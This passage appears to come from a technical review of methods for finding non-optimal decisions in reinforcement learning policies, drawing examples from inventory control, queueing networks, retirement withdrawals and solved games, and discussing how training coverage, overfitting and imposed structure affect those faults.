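The program π-fuzz collects varied states by taking random walks in a simulator. It then runs the policy from each state and from up to 500 harder versions of that state, and compares the results. On a simulated two-lane highway small enough to check exactly, the sample contained an average of 588.7 states where the policy failed more often than necessary, and π-fuzz found an average of 553.2 of them. In a second game, in which the policy lands a spacecraft, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a mistake would have given at least double the true number.

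They also tested a rule about actions: if the policy succeeds in a harder state, it should take the same action in an easier one. Breaking this rule isn't always a mistake, because a different action may work just as well. In highway runs with fixed random events, the action rule identified an average of 40.3 real mistakes, while comparing results identified 71.2. Comparing results requires a simulator that the tester can start in any state. Most standard interfaces don't allow this, and Gross and colleagues built their tool partly to add this ability.

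Comparing results misses violations when the policy does equally badly in both states. Policy B's cost from a stock of 12, for example, looks reasonable next to its even higher cost from a stock of 20. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to pairs where the tested state is harder by at most a known amount. If the policy's extra cost exceeds that amount, the policy is not optimal in the tested state. The paper covers planning problems without randomness, and its software calculates the amounts.

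The same argument works for expected costs in the small shop. A shop with 12 units could set two aside forever and act as if it had 10. Storing them costs at most $2 a day, or $200 in total with a discount factor of 0.99, so the best possible cost from 12 is at most $200 more than from 10. Under B, the cost is about $280 from 10 and $25,800 from 12. B must therefore make a mistake at some point after starting with 12 units, and the tester can show this without the base-stock theorem or the optimal policy.

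Newer methods compare the policy with other ways of acting from the same state. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses earlier versions of the policy saved during training. If one of them does better from some state, the final policy is not optimal there. This could work well for states visited early in training but not later, since an earlier version may still handle them correctly. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) replaces one planned action with an irrelevant one and lets the agent plan again. If the new plan is shorter, the original was not optimal.

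Some metamorphic tests can detect only that a policy has changed. *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines nine general relations for deep reinforcement learning agents. On average, these relations detected 84% of deliberately damaged copies of an agent. The paper sets its thresholds by assuming that the original agent was correct, so its tests can show that an update has damaged a policy, but not that the original policy was already violating a rule.

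### What a violation costs

Passing a structural test doesn't show that a policy is good. A policy that always orders the same amount never orders more when stock is higher, and it satisfies all the Morton–Zipkin bounds because all its derivatives are zero. In the small shop, demand averages 1.5 units a day, so stock keeps growing if the shop always orders 2 units, and the queue of waiting customers keeps growing if it always orders 1.

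A comparison with an exact solution can catch this. On a small enough problem, dynamic programming gives the best actions in every state, and the tester can count the states where the policy chooses something else. Where several actions tie for best, any of them should count as correct. The table gives these counts for the small shop at stocks from 0 to 20, along with the total discounted cost from two starting stocks. Policy A is the optimal base-stock rule with a level of 5, and policy C matches it at stocks from 0 to 5 but orders one unit at any higher stock.

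| Policy | Adjacent pairs that fail, of 20 | States that disagree with the optimum, of 21 | Cost from a stock of 5 | Cost from a stock of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (optimal) | 0 | 0 | $263 | $290 |
| B | 1 | 10 | $263 | $25,800 |
| C | 1 | 15 | $263 | $340 |
| Always order 2 | 0 | 20 | $5,300 | $6,000 |

B and C have the same violation rate, and C differs from the optimum in more states than B does. But when the shop starts with 12 units, C costs only about $50 more than A, while B costs about $25,500 more. The policy that always orders 2 units passes the structural test but is expensive from both starting stock levels.

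The last column is for a forced start, in which the tester puts the policy in a chosen state and lets it run. The loss from state s is V*(s) − V(s), the best possible return from s minus the policy's own. Eisenhut and colleagues define a policy's mistakes this way and point out that deciding whether a state has a loss is as hard as finding an optimal plan. Comparing the policy's return with its usual return isn't enough, because a bad start itself adds cost. Even under A, starting with 12 units costs about $27 more than starting with 5.

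When testers cannot compute V*, they can run a better policy from the same state, or the same policy with its suspicious orders corrected. Any improvement is a lower limit on the true loss. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) formalises this approach with optimistic and pessimistic bounds on what is achievable. Using the same simulated demands for both runs reduces the noise. Averaging over many demand sequences also helps, because on a single sequence a good decision can turn out worse than a bad one by luck.

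The loss measured after a forced start includes every mistake the policy makes from that point on, so it can't be blamed on the first action alone. To isolate one action, the tester can let the policy act once and then switch to a good policy. B's first order accounts for only about $25 of the roughly $25,500 that B loses when it starts from a stock of 12.

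## Comparisons in queues, finance and solved games

Trained policies can also be compared with exact solutions outside inventory problems. Some queueing and retirement problems are small enough to solve by dynamic programming, and computers have completely solved several board games. If deep reinforcement learning policies generally have faults in rarely visited states, those faults should appear in these problems too.

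### A single queue

In one queueing problem, a single server can work at several speeds. Working faster shortens the queue but uses more energy per minute. Under standard assumptions, the best speed never falls as the queue grows, so the best policy is a set of queue-length thresholds at which the server changes speed.

Walton and Nicolosi (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three policy gradient algorithms, REINFORCE, A2C and PPO, on such a queue with five speeds. They computed the best threshold rule by dynamic programming. The algorithms earned average rewards of −6.327, −6.326 and −6.329 respectively, which the paper describes as near-optimal. The paper compares learning speeds and queue lengths, but doesn't report which of the five speeds each policy chose at each queue length, so the learned policies may or may not be monotone. It also doesn't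 report how often training visited each length.

The printed cost formula may also make the task easier. Its energy term is proportional to speed, but doubling the speed halves the average service time, so serving a customer uses the same energy on average at any speed. The fastest speed is then best at every queue length, and the optimal policy never switches speeds. Walton and Nicolosi write that their computed optimum does switch, though they don't give the switching points, so the simulation may have used a different cost formula.

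At the fastest speed, the server is busy 40% of the time, and there are 20 or more customers only about one hundred-millionth of the time (0.4²⁰). Suppose a learned policy used the fastest speed up to 19 customers and the slowest from 20 upwards. This would raise the average queue by less than 0.01%, which is smaller than the difference of about 0.05% between the three algorithms' rewards. But if the queue reached 40, the faulty policy would take about 35 times as long to bring it back below 20. Training is unlikely to correct the fault, because each run starts from a state in which an earlier run ended, and long queues are as rare among these states as in normal operation.

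Another result shows that the reward comparison is coarse. A2C's reward rose by 1.1% when the networks also received the previous queue length. This information can't improve on the optimal policy in this queue, because arrivals and service times are memoryless. Either the policies without it were about 1% short of the optimum, or the measurements were off by about that much.

### Networks of queues

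Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted PPO to networks with several servers. Their smallest network has two servers and three classes of job, and its lowest possible average number of jobs can be calculated by dynamic programming. The learned policy came within 0.5% of this optimum in five of six load settings. In the sixth, where both servers are busy 90% of the time, the average was 16.5 jobs, 8% above the optimum of 15.2. A version of the algorithm with less noisy value estimates reduced the excess to about 1%, using roughly a tenth as much simulated data per round. This suggests that most of the gap was probably caused by noise in the estimates rather than a shortage of data.

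These comparisons are of cost, but for another system, the N-model, Dai and Gluzman also compared actions. Server 1 handles only class 1 jobs, while server 2 can handle both classes but takes twice as long over class 1. A waiting class 1 job costs 3 per unit of time and a class 2 job costs 1. A good rule is for server 2 to favour class 1 only when the class 1 queue is long, and the best fixed threshold is 11 jobs. Server 2 removes cost faster by working on class 1, at a rate of 3 × ½ = 1.5 against 1 for class 2, but if it takes class 1 jobs when there are only a few, server 1 runs out of work.

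The researchers mapped the probability that server 2 favours class 1 for every state with up to 50 jobs in each class. They drew the map after 1, 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training and compared it with the optimal policy and the threshold rule. Such maps could reveal a violation anywhere in that range. But the paper doesn't count the states where the learned and optimal actions differ or mark those visited in training, so it doesn't show whether disagreements cluster in rare states.

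Heavy traffic also makes it easier to cover many states. The N-model runs at 95% of capacity. A single queue at that load holds 20 or more customers about 36% of the time, so ordinary runs include many long queues. A policy can therefore have sound structure across a wide range of queue lengths in a busy system and still be untested in a quiet one.

Some policies can't keep the optimal structure everywhere, however well training covers the states. In *Finding Optimal Policy for Queueing Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Scheinberg (2022) study one server with several queues. The best policy is the c-μ rule, which serves the non-empty queue with the highest product of waiting cost and service rate. Their policy, which is not a deep network, scores each queue by a weighted sum of all the queue lengths and turns the scores into probabilities. They prove that it can come as close as desired to the c-μ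 rule for queues up to any fixed length, but only if its weights grow without limit.

The construction depends on a fixed maximum queue length. With two queues of up to ten customers, it favours the first queue whenever 11s₁ is greater than s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the queue lengths. If the first queue should have priority, this is correct for every length up to ten. But with one customer in the first queue and 12 in the second, the policy serves the second. It still has the weaker switch-type structure, because adding customers to the first queue never makes the server leave it. A ReLU network is also linear far from its training data, so it can fail in the same way.

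Two later studies use a proved structure to design the learning algorithm. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Media Streaming at the Wireless Edge* (2024) applies this method to video buffers, where the best service level depends on whether the buffer is above or below a threshold. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Routing Jobs in Heterogeneous Queueing Systems* (2024) applies it to servers of different speeds and proves that improving a threshold policy gives another threshold policy. Neither approach tests whether an unconstrained network would find the structure.

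### Withdrawals in retirement

The known optimal structure held widely in a financial problem. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (Chen and Dang, 2026) considers a 65-year-old who retires with $1 million. Each year for 30 years, the retiree withdraws between $35,000 and $60,000 and divides the rest between shares and a risk-free asset. The aim is to maximise total expected withdrawals plus the average final wealth in the worst 5% of outcomes.

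Theory suggests a threshold rule for withdrawals. *A Stochastic Control Approach to Defined Contribution Plan Decumulation* (2020) shows for a closely related problem that the best withdrawal is nearly always the minimum or the maximum, and always one of the two if the retiree can adjust it continuously. Chen and Dang computed a reference policy on a fine grid, with a value of 1,605.2 thousand dollars. They then trained one network for withdrawals and one for investments, each with two hidden layers of five units.

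Maps of both networks' decisions over time and wealth agreed closely with the reference across what the paper calls the relevant wealth region, including along typical paths of wealth. The withdrawal network kept the actions in the right order and located the boundary between minimum and maximum withdrawals, but it replaced the sudden jump there with a steep slope across a thin band.

The researchers also measured overfitting, by testing each policy on 2.56 million new market histories. The table shows averages over 100 training runs.

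| Market histories in training | Value on the training histories | Value on new histories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 1,629.4 | 1,589.4 | 40.1 |
| 25,600 | 1,609.4 | 1,604.4 | 5.0 |
| 256,000 | 1,607.9 | 1,606.1 | 1.8 |

With the smallest sample, the networks appeared to beat the reference in training but did worse than it on new histories. Training and testing used the same starting wealth and market model, so the gap comes from overfitting to the sample. Training on more histories nearly eliminated this gap.

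The test provides little evidence about unusual levels of wealth, because every run starts with $1 million. Market returns spread wealth out over the years, but in the first year the networks train only on $1 million. Their decisions for someone who retires with $500,000 therefore depend on what they learned from other years and wealth levels. Chen and Dang report no error rate for such states and no runs that start there. They mark typical levels of wealth on the maps, but don't count how often training visited each level.

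At very high wealth, a disagreement about investments may not be a mistake, because final wealth affects the objective only if it falls below about $130,000. Suppose the retiree has $1 million left after the second-to-last withdrawal. The last withdrawal and the $130,000 together require $190,000, so the retiree could put up to 80% of the money in shares and still meet both if the shares became worthless. Every allocation in that range is equally good. *Machine Learning and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation for Optimal Decumulation* (2023) breaks such ties with a tiny extra reward for final wealth, which hardly changes the results. The withdrawal decision has no such tie, because taking less than $60,000 would lower the objective. A test at high wealth should therefore judge the investment and withdrawal networks separately.

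### Nim

Games are a harder test because a single wrong move can turn a win into a loss. AlphaZero-style programs learn by playing against themselves. One part of the network suggests moves, another estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Adding the heap sizes in binary without carrying gives the nim-sum. If it is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player wins by making it zero. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the first four have a nim-sum of zero, so the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

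In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. They checked every position on the smallest board and 10,000 random positions on each of the others.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct predictions of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

A network that always predicted a win for the player to move would also be right 90% of the time. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, so the player to move is losing in 384 of the 3,840 positions. The suggested moves are better evidence of learning. They were clearly better than random with five heaps, but hardly better with seven.

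Zhou and Riis attribute the failure mainly to the rule itself. Adding one counter to any heap turns every losing position into a winning one, and neural networks have difficulty learning such abrupt changes. This problem differs from poor coverage because it can cause errors even in states visited during training. The study doesn't record how often training visited each position, so we can't tell from it whether errors were more common in rarely visited ones. Its random positions also differ from those in real games. Losing positions are rare among all possible positions, but they make up about half the positions in a well-played game because every winning move leaves the opponent in one.

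Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly from every legal position. A champion can know much less than an expert. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. After that, every move removes one single-counter heap, so neither player has a real choice. A champion needs to know only the first move, while an expert has to know whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even. This resembles the difference between a policy that is optimal from its training starts and one that is optimal in every state.

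### Chess

In chess, search often makes up for the network's errors. Zhou and Riis give an exception from a game between the programs Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela also missed a forced checkmate in a puzzle after 60 million positions. These examples show that a very strong program can miss forced checkmates, but not how often this happens.

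Endgame tables list perfect play for every position with only a few pieces, so they can be used to measure a player's error rate. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to grade human chess players. For a self-play program, one could also compare the error rate in each position with how often that position occurred in training.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, come closer to such a comparison. They used exact solvers to check moves in Connect Four on the standard board and in Chomp, both in full games and in positions reached by random legal moves. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with all squares below and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

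The study tested a standard AlphaZero-style agent and a second version whose training also used the solver's best moves. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver's.

| Game | Agent | Full games | Positions from random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 58.9% (33 of 56) |
| Connect Four | Solver-assisted | 84.9% | 76.8% (43 of 56) |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 50.0% (17 of 34) |
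| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Solver-assisted | 94.8% | 100% (34 of 34) |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 40.0% (14 of 35) |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Solver-assisted | 100% | 82.9% (29 of 35) |

In five of the six rows, the agent did worse in the random positions. The clearest case is the solver-assisted agent on the 10 × 11 board, which made no mistakes in 60 full games but six in 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that this agent is brittle in positions that perfect play may never reach. But the same method gave the opposite result on the 9 × 10 board, and the random samples are small. The two sets of positions may also differ in difficulty, and Kong and colleagues didn't count how often the agent visited them in training.

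The standard agent's mistakes don't fit the inventory pattern. Its first move was wrong in all 60 games on each rectangular Chomp board. Every full game includes the opening position, so a lack of visits can't explain this error. The agent played Chomp consistently well only near the end, when few squares were left. In Connect Four, its first mistake came on average within the first two moves.

Kong and colleagues propose that self-play gives a weak training signal because an agent can make a losing move and still win if its opponent also errs. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 14% of the positions that the solver classed as lost. In Chomp, this happened in 3% to 4% of such positions, so the explanation has less support there. Kong and colleagues didn't vary the amount of search or the size of the network, either of which could also matter.

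On square Chomp boards, the standard agent played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues recorded. The 10 × 10 board has about 185,000 possible positions and the 9 × 10 board only about 92,000, so size can't explain the result. But a square board has a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. After the first move, this strategy meets at most 100 positions on the 10 × 10 board. An agent could follow it perfectly and still play badly from almost every other position. Kong and colleagues report no random-position test for the square boards, so the perfect games are evidence that the agent is a champion in Zhou and Riis's sense, but not that it is an expert.

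## Experiments on narrow training states and overfitting

The Amazon maps and some of the game tests link faults to rarely visited states. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes the training states or the amount of data and tests whether the faults disappear.

### Two causes and their cures

One can define each cause by what would cure it. More samples from the same distribution cure overfitting, and different states cure narrow coverage.

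Both kinds of fault can occur in the small shop. If a waiting customer costs $14.90, levels 5 and 6 are nearly tied, and a network trained on 1,000 days of demand might order up to 6 when it has 3 units. Like policy B, it might also order 4 units at a stock of 12, a level that never occurs when runs start with 0 to 5 units. Far more demand data would correct the choice between 5 and 6, and starting some runs with up to 20 units would correct the order at 12. Neither change would correct both faults.

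An experiment that separates the causes would therefore vary the two independently. In the shop, one would expect these results:

| Opening stocks in training | 1,000 days of demand | 10 million days of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Faults at 3 and 12 | Fault at 12 |
| 0 to 20 | Fault at 3 | No faults |

The number of weight updates should be the same in all four cases. Real results would be less clear-cut, because a network uses the same weights for all states. Both fixes can also address the same fault. If one run in a million starts with 12 units, ten million runs contain about ten such starts.

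Some studies cover part of this design. Chen and Dang varied the number of market histories but kept the starting wealth fixed. Maggiar and colleagues widened the range of opening stock levels in the returns problem but did not train a second network on a narrow range.

Most other experiments measure reward, which is weaker evidence about structure. A policy that earns less than another from the same state must take a wrong action at some point, but that action need not break a monotone or threshold rule.

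### Overfitting to what the agent sees

Agents playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* can learn to rely on the on-screen timer. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 new ones. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds, which change as the player advances. An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target reward in training. Hiding the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

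To isolate this effect, Song and colleagues kept the environment's rules fixed and changed only what the agent sees. Each observation contains one copy of the state that is encoded the same way in every level and a second copy that is scrambled differently in each level.

A version with a single number shows why this is overfitting. Suppose the best action in state s is −s. Level 1 shows the agent (s, s) and level 2 shows (s, −s). Consider policies that weight the two numbers by α and 1 − α:

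action = −[α × first number + (1 − α) × second number].

In level 1, every α gives the right action. In level 2, the action is −(2α − 1)s, so a policy with α = ½ does nothing. Training on more starting states in level 1 doesn't help, because the two numbers are equal in all of them. Training on both levels forces α to be 1. Conversely, new starting states can fix the fault at a stock of 12, but more demand data can't.

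This is also one of the few experiments that bear directly on structure. The environment is a linear quadratic regulator, whose optimal policy is known and gives the scrambled copy a weight of zero. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the unwanted weight. In longer runs, the gap between training and test costs grew roughly with the square root of the number of scrambled inputs.

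Larger networks did not overfit more. Extra layers reduced the gap in the linear problem, even though they don't let a linear policy represent anything new. In another test, image networks received only the scrambled copy, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. A small network memorised 30 levels but not 50, while the largest could not memorise two.

### Unfamiliar positions in a video game

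*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment that varied both the amount of training and the states it covered. The experiment used Amidar, an arcade game in which the player earns points by moving along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action from the screen image and picks the action with the highest estimate.

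They tested the agent in states that its own policy visits, in reachable states that it doesn't visit, and in unreachable states. To produce the reachable but unvisited states, they let a person or another agent play the first 100 to 900 steps, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. For unreachable states, they rebuilt the game so that they could remove or shift enemies, add or fill in line segments, and move the player's starting position.

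In one example, filling in a single segment before the game started cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeated its usual moves would have lost little more than the points for that segment. This shows that the policy played far worse than it could have after the change, even if the best policy is unknown. After such changes, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. The changed games were not much harder in themselves, since agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%.

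Witty and colleagues then tried three changes to training:

| Change | Effect in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|
| Training for about 50 million actions instead of 10 to 40 million | Slightly worse |
| Starting each training run with 50 random actions | Almost twice the reward, after human play and in unreachable states |
| Using a smaller network | Better in some cases |

The random actions helped most, which points to narrow coverage. But the experiment does not quite match the four-way design. The researchers note that longer training also changes which states the agent learns from. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, extra runs also don't provide fresh samples as extra days of demand do. And the researchers varied training time only for the standard agent, so the results don't show whether longer training would have helped an agent with random starts.

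The scores come from a 2018 agent and are weak evidence of what newer agents can do. Later studies in environments small enough to inspect have explained how such failures arise.

### Policy confounding

A policy can create misleading correlations in its own training data. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze.

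The agent starts at the left end, where it sees a green or a purple signal. It has to walk to the right end and enter the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 point for entering the correct goal, loses 1 point for entering the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

Early in training, the agent wanders, so its location is unrelated to the signal. Once it learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location indicates which signal it saw. Because the green goal is then always correct on the upper path, remembering the signal no longer earns extra reward there. As training continues on these two paths, the network can come to rely on location alone.

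The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that saw green ends up on the lower path, walks to the purple goal and loses a point instead of gaining one. The agent could have walked to this position in the original maze during training, but had stopped doing so.

Formally, a set of variables is confounded by the policy if observing their values and setting them directly lead to different predictions. For example, when the trained policy reaches the green goal, the reward is always 1. If someone instead placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward would be 1 or −1, averaging zero if both signals were equally likely. Suau and colleagues prove that this confounding occurs whenever the visited states can be handled with fewer variables than the full state space requires.

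They compared two algorithms in this maze and two others. PPO trains only on runs of the current policy, while DQN trains on stored experience that includes runs of many earlier policies. PPO's reward in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell once the policy had settled, although its training reward stayed high. DQN did well in both versions of each maze when it stored 100,000 past steps. When it stored only the last 10,000, its performance on the ice fell as well. Continuing to take 10% of actions at random prevented this. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones worked in the Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door, a maze where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

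The researchers also tested the policy directly by swapping only the remembered signal and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. This confirmed that PPO's policy had come to ignore a signal it needed. Slices through an inventory policy similarly show how the action changes when part of the state varies and the rest stays fixed.

A network that manages a shop's stock could learn a similar habit. If the shop restocks to 100 units every morning, each order equals the previous day's demand. A network that sees both stock and demand could learn to reorder the previous day's demand and ignore the stock. Its orders would be right on every ordinary day. But if another branch sent over 200 extra units, a shop following the base-stock rule would stop ordering, while this network would keep reordering the previous day's demand and never clear the excess. Because its orders wouldn't rise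 with stock, it would pass a monotonicity test while violating the base-stock rule.

Training with random opening stocks discourages a policy of reordering only what was sold. A shop that opens with 150 units and follows this policy pays for the excess throughout the run, so training pushes the network to respond to stock. This may be one reason why the Amazon network for instant delivery, which was trained with random opening stocks, had the correct slope.

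### Giving rare failures more weight

The training algorithm can strengthen or weaken such habits. A policy gradient algorithm can weight each sampled action by its value Q(s, a) or by its advantage, which is Q(s, a) minus the average value of the state. Both weightings give the same gradient on average, but their gradient estimates differ in the limited batches used for training.

Suau (2025) works this out for Key2Door in *Breaking Habits*. In training, the agent starts near the key, so it almost always has the key by the time it reaches the last cell before the door. In the test, the agent starts next to the door without the key. Suppose a network ignores the key and uses only the agent's location. The table shows the weights for stepping to the door from the last cell.

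| Chance of taking the best action | Share of visits with the key | With the key: Q, advantage | Without the key: Q, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1, 0.305 | 0, −0.695 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1, 0.006 | 0, −0.994 |

With Q-values, every success pushes the network towards the door with full weight, and a failure has zero weight and changes nothing. With advantages, a routine success has almost no effect, whereas a rare failure pushes strongly the other way. Suau proves the general formula

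advantage = (1 − p) × [Q(s, a) − Q̄],

where p is the share of this state and action among all visits that look the same to the network, and Q̄ is the average value of the others.

PPO agents trained on advantages did well in all three mazes and in their altered versions, while those trained on Q-values did well only in the originals. Standard PPO already uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier study. Rescaling may explain this, since most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, and Suau found that doing so removed the benefit in Key2Door.

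Varying the batch size helps separate the two causes, because a larger batch contains more samples from the same distribution. Larger batches improved the agents trained on Q-values in two of the mazes but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. So part of the problem in those two mazes was that small batches contained too few of the rare cases.

Advantages cannot fully replace coverage, since a weight of −0.994 has no effect if the agent never reaches the door without the key. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on advantages also kept using varied paths, while the one trained on Q-values settled on a single path for each signal, so some of the benefit may come from broader coverage. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, since the three mazes were built to expose the problem.

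### Starting runs from explored states

Designers can also broaden the training states directly. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) starts each training episode with an exploration phase of random length that ignores reward. The main agent trains only on what happens afterwards, as if the episode had started where the exploration ended.

One experiment illustrates Explore-Go on a cross-shaped grid, where the agent has to reach the centre from the end of one arm. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour, so along the shortest paths the colour alone is enough to tell which way to move. Explore-Go adds up to eight random steps at the start of each episode. The agent then also trains from the other arms against each colour, and colour no longer predicts the right move. Over 100 repetitions, ordinary PPO learned the training tasks almost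 perfectly but was unreliable against a new colour, where Explore-Go did significantly better.

Training on more tasks with independently drawn colours and starting arms would break the link between colour and direction, and so would training on more states within the same four tasks. Either change should therefore fix this failure, so an improvement from a wider range of starting states doesn't rule out overfitting as a contributing cause.

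Results were mixed on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. After training on 200 levels, Explore-Go appeared better than PPO on new levels in three games and slightly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other 11. The researchers suspect that Explore-Go's exploration phase often failed to reach usefully different states.

In a revised paper, Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go in Four Rooms, which is small enough to compute the exact value of every state. They used 200 training tasks and 200 test tasks that training could not reach. With both DQN and PPO, Explore-Go did better on the test tasks than the standard agents for the same total number of environment steps. A larger sample cannot explain the gain, because Explore-Go discards its exploration steps and therefore trained on less data.

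Two versions of DQN that explored heavily throughout training tried more of the possible states and actions than the standard agent, but they did worse than Explore-Go on the test tasks and estimated values less accurately. DQN's estimate for one state depends on its estimate for the next, so if an exploratory move leads to a state the agent never continues from, an error there spreads back to earlier states. When a run starts from such a state and continues under the agent's own policy, the agent experiences the actual consequences. Weltevrede and colleagues say their results don't fully isolate this trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

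For a shop that trains a Q-network, this suggests starting whole runs with 200 units and letting the policy sell the excess, rather than only adding random orders to ordinary runs. This matters less for DirectBackprop, which calculates the reward of the whole run and doesn't need value estimates. Accurate values also don't guarantee the right structure, because a small error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values.

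### Queues without a maximum length

A mistake in managing a queue can lead to states the network has never seen. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied a server that chooses between two queues at each step. The agent starts with a random policy and learns during a single endless run without resets. The server wastes a step if it chooses an empty queue while customers wait in the other.

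PPO, trained to minimise the total queue length, chose to serve an empty queue in about 40% of steps. Counting these actions measures the structural fault more directly than reward does. A server that wastes 40% of its steps can keep up only if the load is below 60% of its capacity. Above that, the queues keep growing, and a network trained on queues of 10 may have to act on queues of 10,000. If its choices there are no better, the queues grow longer still. Standard PPO was unstable in all the main experiments, which covered six queueing systems.

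Pavse and colleagues added one to each queue length and took the logarithm before giving it to the network. This turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2, so long queues are closer to the inputs seen in training. They also added to each step's cost the change in a second quantity, such as the sum of the squared queue lengths. Reducing a queue from 10 to 9 lowers this sum by 19, which makes useful actions easier to distinguish. The changes add up to the quantity's final value minus its initial value, so their average over a long run goes to zero if the queues stay short, and the optimal policy is unchanged.

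With the squared cost alone, the agent soon stopped choosing empty queues in the basic system and, 95% of the time, kept the total length at 20 or below. In a harder system with unreliable connections, it did much worse unless the queue lengths were transformed. But transforming the lengths without changing the cost left the agent unstable, even when the transformation squeezed all lengths into a fixed range, so unfamiliar inputs were not the only problem.

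The other problem, noise, appears before the queues grow long. A new customer may arrive just as the server finishes with another, so a good action can seem to achieve nothing. In the first batch of 128 random steps, choosing an empty queue looked only 0.09 standard deviations worse than average, compared with 0.25 with the added cost. Larger batches might also make the bad action easier to detect, though this comparison doesn't test that. The failure seems to start with too little information about familiar states, then spread as the policy chooses poorly in unfamiliar ones.

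In four of the six systems, the modified agents matched or beat MaxWeight, a standard queueing rule that uses knowledge of the system. Every method was unstable under the heaviest load. Dai and Gluzman had an easier starting point for their queueing networks, because they began with a stable policy and used training runs of limited length.

A designer can also use the learned policy only while queues are short. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) does this, switching to a known stable rule once queues exceed a limit that depends on a threshold U. It learns the system's transition probabilities and computes a policy from them, instead of training a policy network. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap between its average queue length and the optimum is at most a polynomial in U divided by an exponential in U. This is because the probability of a long queue falls exponentially as U rises,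 while the added queueing during the return to short queues grows only polynomially. The same approach would fix policy B in the small shop, because using B up to a stock of 10 and ordering nothing above that gives policy A, the optimal rule.

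## Training with the known structure imposed

A rule to order nothing above 10 units repairs policy B after training. Designers can also impose a known structure during training, either by penalizing violations in the reward or by building a network that cannot violate the structure. If a policy trained either way earns the same as an ordinary network in familiar states but more in unfamiliar ones, the ordinary network probably lacked the structure in the unfamiliar states.

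### Penalties for violations

Maggiar and colleagues retrained their networks for delayed delivery with a penalised reward. In each period, the network receives

R − λ Σ max(0, g)²,

where R is the ordinary reward and the sum runs over the inequalities in the Morton–Zipkin bounds. The penalty is their violation measure, applied to the states of the training runs, and λ sets its weight.

The values of λ tested ranged from 100 to 1,000,000. At 100,000, a slope that is wrong by 0.1 adds a penalty of 1,000 per period, which is large relative to the average reward of around 4,500. Even if the policy spends only one period in 1,000 in such a state, the penalty averages 1 per period, and the reward lost there may be far smaller. The penalty therefore strengthens the weak signal from rarely visited states.

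The penalty has no direct effect on states that training never visits, because the objective averages it over the same states as the reward. Policy B follows the base-stock rule at every stock level its training runs reach, so its penalty is zero and it ties with policy A however large λ is. The penalty can improve behavior in unvisited states only through the weights that all states share. Maggiar and colleagues acknowledge that they can only hope the properties will spread.

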